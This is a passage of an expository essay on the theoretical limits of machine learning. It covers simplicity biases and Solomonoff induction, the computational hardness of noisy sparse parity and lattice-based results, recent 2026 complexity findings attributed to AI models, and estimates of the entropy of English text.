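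Language models showed a similar preference. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and fell more steeply for larger versions of GPT-3. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the team also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters. These were also more likely to produce repetitive sequences than irregular ones. But that test used strings of only ten symbols and measured simplicity by the length of the repeating pattern, so it is weak evidence about the complicated regularities in language or science.

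Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to explanations of this kind. Learning theory has theorems connecting good generalisation to a small class of rules, but none connecting it to the simplicity of an individual rule. For example, under the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, a rule that has a 1,000-bit description and fits 20,000 random examples perfectly has a true error of at most about 13%, with 99% confidence. But the bound holds for any description language fixed before seeing the data, including one that gives short descriptions to bizarre rules. Its usefulness depends on real data having short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an empirical fact that no theorem guarantees.

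Past success cannot fully justify the choice of bias either. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) treat each problem as a single example and apply the counting argument again. If all sequences of problems are equally likely, then having solved a thousand problems with one bias gives no reason to expect it to work on the next. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that simplicity has worked as a bias so far, but expecting it to keep working is itself an inductive bias.

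### Predicting with every program at once

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that assumes as little as possible about the data beyond the fact that some program could produce them. Solomonoff induction runs every program that might have produced the data and averages their predictions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts.

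Its performance guarantee takes one step to derive. If the true source is a program of L bits, the average gives the data at least 2^−L times the probability that the true program gives them. Taking logarithms, the method's total loss exceeds that of the true program by at most L bits, however long the data go on. Solomonoff proved a related bound in 1978, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state as

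total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant.

Here μ is the true source, K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and the error at each step is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities. When the source is deterministic, the number of wrong predictions is on the order of K(μ), as Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

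For text, this bound could be far below the loss that present methods achieve, or it could be too loose to be useful. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best 1e24 FLOP training run uses about 1.8 trillion tokens and ends about 0.2 bits per token above the irreducible loss. If the source of human text could be described in a billion bits, Solomonoff induction would average less than 0.001 bits per token above the irreducible loss over the same data. If the description took a trillion bits, the bound would be about 0.55 bits per token, which would not guarantee any improvement. Nobody knows which description length is closer to the truth.

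No computer can carry out the method. It would have to determine which programs will eventually produce another symbol and which will run forever without producing one, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and reverse its answer, yet the predictor never does better than chance on it.

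Approximations exist, but the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be extremely close to the ideal on average and still make errors that grow exponentially with the complexity of the source. A source of K bits has a weight of only about 2^−K in the average, so a predictor can predict it badly and still be close to the ideal on average. Each extra bit of complexity halves that weight, which doubles the error that the same average gap permits.

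### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether some short, elegant algorithm could at least learn all reasonably simple sequences. He gave the predictor unlimited data, time and memory, and required only that it eventually stop making mistakes.

An extension of Putnam's argument shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. A program can defeat any predictor by running it and outputting the opposite of each prediction. This program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than itself. Legg also showed that a complexity slightly above n is enough, by constructing a predictor that runs all programs of up to n bits side by side. This predictor would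 be far too slow to use in practice.

This result limits learners that must handle every sequence, but it doesn't show how well a short algorithm can do on the sequences people care about. A trivial program that always predicts zero will eventually succeed on a sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros, even though the sequence is far more complex than the program. The sequences in Legg's proof also come from a program that contains the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. Weather and grammar don't react to predictions this way, though an opponent in a game or a trader in a market might.

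Ebtekar and colleagues propose a way to supply the complexity that such results require. They give Solomonoff induction access to everything the learner already knows, such as stored files or the contents of the internet, and measure the length of programs given that information. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of bits to write out, but a learner that already has a copy needs only a few to refer to it. They prove that another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data, apart from a constant that depends on the choice of computer. That information must have a source, such as earlier data, a human designer or, in animals, evolution.

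This partly answers the objection about description languages, because a learner with several languages can use whichever gives the shortest description. It is the most complete answer so far to the no-free-lunch theorems, but it still relies on a method that nobody can run. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal computer, so Solomonoff induction gives little guidance on which practical method to prefer.

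### What a ceiling depends on

An upper limit on learning efficiency has a definite value only once we specify the tasks the learner will face and what it knows beforehand. The four-input problem shows how much that value can change. In each row below, the listed labellings are equally likely and the learner sees the first three labels.

| What the learner knows | Possible labellings | Best possible accuracy on the fourth label |
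|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 50% |
| The labels follow a threshold pattern | 5 | 80% |
| They follow a threshold pattern with at least one yes | 4 | 100% |

In the last row the learner needs no examples, because the fourth label is yes in every remaining pattern. Wolpert and Macready describe the general case geometrically, representing an algorithm and a distribution of problems as two vectors. The algorithm's expected performance depends on how well the vectors align. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, have in effect aligned algorithms with the versions of the problem that researchers care about.

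A general learner could be nearly optimal across many tasks if the tasks share enough structure, or if the learner can easily work out which kind of task it faces. The second condition is easier to meet than the no-free-lunch theorems might suggest. Suppose a learner averages the predictions of 1,000 specialists, starting with equal weights. Its total loss exceeds that of the best specialist by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, by the same argument as for Solomonoff induction. With 100 million specialists, the limit is about 27 bits. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar calculation for cross-validation. If someone uses 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models, then with 99% confidence the chosen model's test error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples.

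A general learner needs only a little more data than a specialist when a few bits are enough to pick out the right specialist. It can need far more when the specialist starts with a billion bits of knowledge that the general learner lacks. Broad training reduces this gap, since a model already trained on chemistry texts does not have to learn chemistry again from each new chemical dataset.

The history of machine learning suggests that real tasks share a lot of structure. Ebtekar and colleagues note that networks with only a few built-in assumptions about images replaced hand-designed methods of describing them, and then largely gave way to networks with even weaker assumptions. Transformers now handle text, images and tables, which once needed separate methods. This shows that one design can do well on many tasks, but it could still need far more data than the best possible learner.

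Goldblum and colleagues found that a large vision Transformer beat GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, on the large ImageNet dataset but did significantly worse on the much smaller CIFAR datasets. When they combined the two networks' predictions, with a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet unless the data justified using the Transformer, the combination did well on both the large and small datasets. So the Transformer alone was not close to the best possible performance on small datasets, and a better bias could improve on it there without losing its advantage on large ones.

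Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a standard Transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, which rules out some simple algorithms that would generalise well. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering can do more computation, and Ebtekar and colleagues see them as a move towards general-purpose computing. No one knows how close the best current systems come to the ceiling across real tasks, and this may stay unknown even if progress stops. Finding a shorter program for data shows that the data are simpler than they looked, but Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that, beyond a certain length, no one can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

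## When does learning need too much computation?

A learner may have more than enough data to determine the answer and still be unable to find it with a realistic amount of computation. The hidden 100-bit rule, for example, has far too many candidates to check one by one. A cleverer method might avoid most of those checks, but for some rules nobody has found one in decades of trying, and there are good reasons to think none exists.

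### Five relevant bits in a thousand

Suppose each example is a list of 1,000 random bits, and its label is yes when an odd number of the bits in five fixed positions are ones. The learner doesn't know which five positions matter, and random errors flip 10% of the labels. Computer scientists call this problem noisy sparse parity.

There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five positions, so identifying the right set takes about 43 bits. A label that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, so by Fano's inequality a learner needs at least 71 examples to be right nine times in ten. Two hundred examples are plenty, because the true set will match about 180 of the labels, and the chance that any wrong set matches 165 or more is less than one in a million.

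A brute-force learner tests every set against all 200 examples, which takes about 1.7e15 tests. A modern AI chip could run these in minutes, but the computation grows much faster than the information needed.

| Relevant bits out of 1,000 | Bits needed to identify them | Sets to test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 8.3e12 |
| 10 | 78 | 2.6e23 |
| 20 | 138 | 3.4e41 |

With 20 relevant bits, the learner needs roughly three times as many examples as with five, but a brute-force search has to test 4e28 times as many sets. Even at one operation per set, testing them all would take 17 orders of magnitude more computation than a 1e24 FLOP training run.

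Without label errors, the problem is easy. Each example is an exact equation with 1,000 unknowns, one for each position, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than 1,000 examples are enough to solve for the unknowns by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to cancel one unknown at a time. This takes about a billion steps, however many bits are relevant. The method fails when labels are noisy because errors build up as equations are added. If 10% of labels are wrong, the sum of two equations is right 82% of the time, and the sum of thirty only 50.06%.

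Elimination also uses more examples than are needed to identify the relevant bits. About 60 error-free labels would identify five relevant bits, but *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) describes as open Avrim Blum's 1996 question of whether any efficient algorithm can learn sparse parities from so few. Extra data can therefore replace much computation.

Learning can also require a lot of memory. Gaussian elimination on 1,000 unknowns stores about a million bits. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that a learner with less than about n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to learn parities of n bits, even when every label is correct.

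### The fastest known methods

In this field, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No one has found an efficient algorithm for noisy parity.

When any number of the n bits may be relevant, the best known method is from *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. It is a form of elimination that adds far fewer equations together. The method divides the bits into blocks and collects enough examples that many pairs have identical first blocks. Adding the two equations in such a pair cancels the whole block. The method repeats this block by block until a single bit is left. If there are *a* blocks, each final equation is the sum of about 2^(a−1) original ones. Using fewer, wider blocks keeps the noise down, but matching a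 block of b bits takes about 2^b examples. The best balance needs about 2^(cn/log n) examples and as many steps, for some constant c. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) reports that this was still the record.

When only k of n bits are relevant, brute force takes about n^k steps. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) credits Gregory Valiant with a method that takes about n^(0.8k). A related method, in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015), needs a number of examples that grows only with k × log n. It lists every possible half of the set of relevant bits and looks for two halves that together predict the labels unusually well, using fast matrix multiplication to compare many pairs at once. For large k, its running time is about n^(ωk/3), where n^ω is the time it takes to multiply two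 n-by-n matrices.

A faster method of matrix multiplication improves this running time. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 include a method with an exponent of 9/4, down from the previous best of about 2.373. This lowers the exponent for noisy parity from 0.79k to 0.75k. The exponent ω can't go below 2, because a program has to write out all n² entries of the answer, so this approach can never do better than about 0.67k.

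*Finding Skewed Subcubes* conjectures that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. A counterexample would matter beyond parities, because a fast algorithm for sparse noisy parity would also give fast algorithms for learning decision trees and several other kinds of rule from random inputs. None of the theory titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October results, is on noisy parity itself.

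### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in 1993. A learner in this model asks for averages, such as how often bit 7 agrees with the label, and gets each answer to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Many practical methods fit this description, at least roughly. For example, gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts each parameter according to an average over a batch of examples.

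Parities are very hard to learn from averages, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. Fourier analysis shows that the squared correlations between any query and all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can change the answer by more than τ. For all the others, the learner could receive the same answer as if the labels were coin flips.

With τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the 8.25e12 possible sets, so the learner needs more than 800 million queries. Each query requires estimating an average to within 0.01, which takes about 10,000 examples, so the total work is roughly 8e12, the same as the number of sets in the brute-force search. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because the learner needs fewer queries but more examples for each one.

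Blum and colleagues proved this limit in 1994 without relying on unproved assumptions, and it holds even when every label is correct. But it applies only to statistical query learners, which use averages. Gaussian elimination avoids the limit by combining individual examples, and Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method avoids it even with noise. If only roughly the first log n × log log n bits can be relevant, their method learns the parity in polynomial time, which no statistical query learner can do.

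Gradient descent can also, in principle, avoid the statistical query limit. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that it can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it processes one example at a time with very precise arithmetic. Their proof uses a network specially built to run the other algorithm. Ordinary training uses large batches and rounded numbers, so the statistical query limit is probably a better guide to it.

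Experiments support this. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of neural network on sparse parities. On small problems, the networks succeeded after roughly n^(O(k)) steps, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the statistical query limit, although nothing in the networks' design favoured rules with few relevant bits.

The networks showed no visible progress for a long time and then suddenly learned the parity. Barak and colleagues proved that the average gradient is slightly different for relevant bits, so the network does not find them by chance. It gradually strengthens its connections to them long before its loss or accuracy improves. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training has reached a limit.

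### Staircases

Gradient descent can learn some rules with many relevant inputs quickly if parts of the rule are useful on their own. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that a parity is a product, and compare two targets:

- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅

The single product and the sum depend on the same five inputs. In the single product, no group of fewer than five inputs has any correlation with the target. In the sum, x₁ is easy to detect by itself. Once the network depends on x₁, the term x₁x₂ becomes easy to detect, and each later term becomes easy to detect once the network has learned the one before it.

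Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure this in *SGD learning on neural networks* with a quantity called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target adds to those before it, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. It is 5 for the single product and 1 for the sum. For x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ it is 3, because the learner has to find three inputs at once and then two more.

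They conjecture that gradient descent needs time of about d^max(leap, 2), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the total number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 1e15 for the single product and 1e6 for the staircase. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks learning certain functions of inputs drawn from a bell curve, with some technical restrictions on training. The conjecture assumes that the target depends on only a few inputs, so it does not directly describe language.

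Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua showed in 2022 that a network can efficiently learn long parities if its training examples include intermediate results. Learning parities this long from answers alone is infeasible. The intermediate results split one hard problem into many easier ones. The computation needed to learn a skill may therefore depend as much on whether the data include intermediate steps as on the training algorithm.

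### Ciphers and small neural networks

Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that secure ciphers imply limits on learning. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore make as many labelled examples as they like by encrypting random yes-or-no messages, with the encrypted text as the input and the original message as the label. A learner that predicted new labels even slightly better than chance would break the cipher.

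The decryption key may be only a few thousand bits long, so a few thousand examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited computation. Kearns and Valiant concluded that if factoring large numbers is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn every Boolean formula or every finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed set of states), however it represents the rule it learns.

Later results apply to neural networks. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) studied a target that is a cosine wave along one hidden direction, plus a little noise. A network with one hidden layer can approximate this function well. They proved that any polynomial-time method for learning it, whether or not it uses gradients, would yield a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid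 of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a grid point close to the origin, given an inconvenient description of the grid.

This result depends on the noise. Song and colleagues show that when the noise is exponentially small, an algebraic method from 1982 called LLL can find the hidden direction efficiently. Like Gaussian elimination for parities, LLL succeeds on nearly exact data where learning from averages fails.

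*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn all moderately sized networks with two hidden layers, even when the labels contain no noise and the inputs follow a bell curve. The proof assumes that a lattice problem called learning with rounding is hard. So even if a small network could do a task perfectly, finding it from examples may be infeasible.

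### What the results rest on

Except for the limits on learning from averages and on memory, these results depend on unproved assumptions.

| Limit | Assumption | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parities are hard to learn from averages | None | Proved |
| The exponent for sparse noisy parity grows with k | The conjecture itself | Open |
| Boolean formulas and automata are hard to learn | Factoring is hard | A large quantum computer would break it |
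| A noisy periodic neuron is hard to learn | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | No efficient attack known |
| Networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn | Learning with rounding is hard | No efficient attack known |
| The leap determines training time | The conjecture itself | Proved in a special case |

The assumptions are all at least as strong as P ≠ NP, apart from those about a particular training method. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would be easy to solve. It is easy to check whether a small rule fits the data, so finding one would be easy too, and no cipher of this kind would be safe. A proof of the cryptographic limits would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which was still open in early December 2026. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish those limits, because it only means that some cases are hard, and a cipher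 is safe only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October 2026, concerns how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution to certain optimisation problems. In 2010, Ilias Diakonikolas, Ryan O'Donnell and colleagues used it to show that one kind of learning is hard. The learner must find a rule that answers yes when a polynomial of some fixed degree is positive. Even if one such rule fits 99% of the examples, finding one that fits 51% is infeasible in the worst case. This result now assumes only that P ≠ NP, but it applies only to learners that must return a rule of the same kind. The results on noisy parity and those based on cryptography never depended on the conjecture.

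The exponential time hypothesis turned out to be false. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs in late October that a faster algorithm exists. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Any proof of a bound on learning time that assumed the hypothesis no longer holds. The bound may still be true, as Fortnow (2026) notes about such results in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

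OpenAI's algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Ignoring a constant in the exponent, it takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps for n variables, and for a million variables that exponent is still 97% of n. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

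Lattice assumptions matter more for learning, and they also came under attack. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure. Cipher designers use these lattices because the structure makes encryption faster. For one family of them, the algorithm's running time is about n^(log n), only slightly worse than polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standard ciphers would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up needs lattices with a much larger algebraic structure than the standard ciphers use.

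Song and colleagues rely on general lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on these, and CIRG adds that other findings in the same release strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, so the learning result still stands. But other work has reduced the margin of safety. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) attacks learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity in which the equations use arithmetic modulo a larger number. In some parameter ranges, the attack takes about 2^(cn/ln ln n) steps and needs barely more than n examples. The saving is small, since ln ln n does not reach 3 until n is about 500 million. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, uses the new 3-SAT result to get other attacks that are also too slow to matter in practice.

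None of these attacks overturns the limit on periodic neurons, because none runs in polynomial time on general lattices. There may be further weaknesses that are not public. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to new ciphers in early December because of separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

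*Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a theorem in the other direction. In August an OpenAI model proved that a related problem, finding the lattice point closest to a given target, is hard even to approximate within some polynomial factor. This gives only limited support, because cryptography relies on the hardness of much rougher approximations. Most theorists do not expect such a theorem for those rougher approximations, because it would imply that NP equals coNP, which few believe.

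### Is real data this hard?

The main objection to applying these results to AI is that natural data are nothing like ciphers. Noisy parity, for example, is hard partly because the input bits are fair coin flips. If each bit is instead 1 75% of the time, each of the five relevant bits has a correlation of about 0.04 with the label, and the irrelevant bits have none. With 40,000 examples, a learner can then find all five by testing the positions one at a time, in about 40 million steps instead of 1.7e15.

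The problem also becomes easy if the learner can choose its inputs. It can take 51 random inputs, flip one bit at a time in each, and count how often the label changes. Flipping a relevant bit changes the label 82% of the time, and flipping an irrelevant one changes it 18% of the time. About 51,000 labels are enough to tell which of the 1,000 bits are relevant, with less than a 1% chance of any mistake.

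*Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a new example of how choosing inputs can save computation. A halfspace is a rule that adds up an input's weighted features and answers yes if the total is above some threshold. Neeman's algorithm finds a halfspace whose error is within ε of the best possible, even when no halfspace fits the labels well. The best earlier method took n^poly(1/ε) steps, where poly(1/ε) is some power of 1/ε. The new algorithm takes poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε) steps when it can choose inputs, so the power of n no longer grows with the accuracy required. It is no faster than the earlier method when it has only random examples.

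Language also has a lot of the hierarchy that staircases need. Common words help a model predict text before it has learned any grammar, and grammar helps before it has learned any facts. The success of gradient descent on text is good evidence that many useful patterns can be learned in small steps. But this evidence is selective, because patterns that need a large leap would look like noise.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It takes the best description of the data by a model that must run within a time limit, and splits that description into two parts. The length of the model is the epiplexity, which measures the structure such a learner can learn. The remaining unpredictability is the time-bounded entropy, which looks random to the learner.

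A generator that expands a 128-bit key into a gigabyte of pseudorandom bits shows how epiplexity differs from older measures. The gigabyte has very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and the key reproduce it exactly. Solomonoff induction would soon predict it almost perfectly. To any feasible learner, it looks like random noise and has almost no epiplexity. A record of many chess games also comes from short rules and some method of choosing moves, but a limited learner can find a lot of structure in it, such as openings and tactics.

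Computation can therefore create useful information for a limited learner, although in classical information theory no calculation adds information to the data it starts from. The order of the data matters too. A model can learn to predict the product of two large prime numbers if a text gives the primes first, but if the product comes first, the primes look random. Estimates of epiplexity for real datasets have also tracked how well models do on later tasks. These estimates depend on the models used to make them, so they measure what present methods can extract, which may be less than the best feasible method could.

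Some useful targets seem to be as hard to learn as the theory allows. A better training method is unlikely to make it possible to learn to decrypt messages from examples, and the same may be true of predicting the result of a long calculation when the data never show the steps. More computation helps little with such targets. For sparse noisy parity with 1,000 input bits, each additional relevant bit multiplies the work by about 180 at the best known exponent, so a learner with ten thousand times more computation could handle fewer than two additional relevant bits.

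General gains in efficiency don't require progress on these targets. A language model could need far less computation to train without learning to break a cipher, and no hardness result sets a minimum amount of computation for learning to write, program or do research. If the lattice assumptions hold, the results rule out an efficient algorithm that learns everything a small neural network can compute. They also suggest that large savings might come from changing the data. In the five-bit examples, biased inputs, chosen inputs and intermediate steps each cut the work by a factor of millions or more.

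## How much of text is unpredictable?

The irreducible loss is the lowest loss any language model can reach. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor can't know which words a writer will choose. Researchers have been estimating it for English since 1951. By some recent estimates, the best models are now within 10% of it, which makes it seem that learning algorithms have little left to gain.

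### Entropy and loss

Suppose that after a certain opening, writers continue with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. A predictor that knows this gives each word a probability of ½, and its penalty is 1 bit whichever word comes up. A predictor that gives "tea" a probability of ¾ and "coffee" ¼ has a penalty of 0.42 bits for "tea" and 2 bits for "coffee", or 1.21 bits on average. Of that average, 1 bit is the entropy of the next word, and the other 0.21 bits come from using the wrong probabilities.

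The same split applies to any text. Let p be the true probability of a token in its context and q the probability the model gives it. Then

−log q = −log p + log(p/q).

Averaging over all contexts and tokens gives

loss = entropy of the next token given the context + divergence of the model from the true probabilities.

The divergence is never negative, so no predictor can have an average loss below the entropy. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

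The entropy depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor has. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), calculated it for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If all 27 symbols were equally common, each would carry 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each symbol is reduces this to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous symbol as well reduces it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.1. The entropy rate is the limit of this sequence as the amount of known text grows.

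### Guessing and betting

Shannon relied on English speakers' knowledge of their language to go beyond tables of letter frequencies, because there are far too many possible sequences of even ten letters to count. A subject worked through an unfamiliar passage, guessing each letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try.

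The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin who would make the same guesses could use the counts to reconstruct every letter. The entropy of the counts, calculated from how often each number occurs, is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text. For a lower bound, Shannon worked out the least uncertainty that could produce the same counts. The uncertainty is least when, in each context, some letters are equally likely and the rest are impossible.

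When subjects knew the previous 100 letters of a biography of Thomas Jefferson, they guessed the next letter correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 cases. From their guesses, Shannon estimated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The samples were small, so these estimates are noisy. His estimate of the upper bound rose from 1.7 bits with 13 known letters to 2.1 with 14, although knowing more letters can't increase the true bound. He proved the lower bound only for ideal guessers, but rough calculations persuaded him that it also held for his subjects.

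Guess counts show which letter a person thinks most likely, but not how confident the person is. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead. A gambler divides all of their money among the 27 symbols and receives 27 times the stake on the correct one. If one unit of money has grown to S after n letters, then on average

entropy per letter ≤ log₂ 27 − (log₂ S)/n.

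Tune's lecture notes, *Information Theory* (2013), give the result for the Jefferson biography as 1.34 bits per letter. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Cover and King's upper bound for the same text as 1.25 bits. With either figure, the gambler's money grows roughly elevenfold with each letter.

### Language models and longer contexts

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so its loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Models divide text into tokens differently, so researchers usually compare them in bits per byte, where a byte is about one character of English text. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, report that the common compression program gzip compresses Wikipedia text to 2.58 bits per byte, while a Transformer-based method compresses it to 0.85. On excerpts from the Pile, a varied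 collection of text, they quote 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The last two figures are below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, but they don't contradict it. The text is different from Shannon's, and the models use much more than 100 letters of context. Some of the excerpts may also have been in the models' training data.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) measured the loss of four models at different context lengths. Three were existing models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the fourth. On long passages of web text, the loss was still falling at the longest contexts, about 10,000 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, the three existing models had almost identical losses. The researchers' own model, trained on at least a hundred times less data, had higher losses but showed a similar pattern. The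 fall is therefore probably a property of the text and not of one model.

Scheibner and colleagues also found these long-range connections without a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred at a given distance, and calculated how much knowing one character reduces uncertainty about the other. In web text, this reduction was tiny but persisted over thousands of characters. It fell roughly as distance to the power −0.12, so a hundredfold increase in distance lowered it by only about 40%.

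The models' loss on poetry, by contrast, was much higher and seemed to level off as the context grew. This may be because poems are less predictable, or because the models had seen less poetry in training.

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg suggested that the entropy per character falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters known. If this continued indefinitely, the entropy rate of English would be zero. The total information in a text would still grow with its length, but more and more slowly. Under Hilberg's formula, going from 100 to 10,000 characters of context would cut the entropy of the next character tenfold, but Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline. A slower decline could still approach zero. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, calls it an open question whether the entropy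 rate is above zero, and notes that estimates of it converge extremely slowly.

A floor for language models therefore needs a stated context length. A model that sees 500 characters has a higher floor than one that sees 10,000, even on the same text.

### A theory based on the structure of stories

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, tried to derive the entropy of text from its structure. A story consists of episodes, which consist of smaller parts, and so on down to single tokens. Their theory models this structure by randomly splitting a text into at most K pieces, with every way of placing the K − 1 dividers equally likely, and then splitting each piece in the same way. For K = 4, there are 286 ways to place the dividers in a text of ten tokens. Taking the logarithm of the number of possible placements at each split, and adding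 these up over all the splits, gives the entropy of the whole tree of divisions. For long texts, this entropy grows in proportion to length, at about 2.5 nats per token when K = 4.

The team then had language models divide 925 stories from Reddit into meaningful pieces. In a sample of 50 stories, the sizes of the pieces fitted the theory best at K = 4, about the number of items people can hold in working memory. The loss of Llama 3.3 70B on the full set was 2.56 nats per token, close to the 2.5 that the theory predicts. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. The best K was 2 or 3 for children's stories and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured entropy rose with K.

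The close match is hard to interpret, because the tree records where a story divides but none of its words. If real trees were as varied as the random ones, they would account for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats and leave almost nothing for the choice of words. Real trees are probably less varied, since the fit covered only the sizes of the pieces, and the language models' divisions followed clause boundaries much more closely than random ones did. The theory may explain why some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, but it does not show that a better model could not get below 2.5 nats.

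### Extrapolating to the floor

Another way to estimate the floor is to fit a scaling law to measured losses and extrapolate to an infinitely large model with infinite data. In the Chinchilla formula, the estimate is the constant E, chosen so that the losses minus E best fit the formula's power laws.

At four characters per token, the 2022 value of 1.69 nats is about 0.61 bits per character, and the corrected value of 1.82 from Besiroglu and colleagues is about 0.66. The two formulas give almost the same total loss for Chinchilla itself, about 1.94 and 1.97 nats. But the correction reduces the part above the floor, which is the apparent room for improvement, by more than a third, from about 0.25 to 0.15 nats.

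Fitting a curve to models' losses can't determine the floor precisely unless some of the models are already very close to it. Otherwise, a high floor with a large exponent, meaning a fast approach, produces losses much like those from a low floor with a small exponent.

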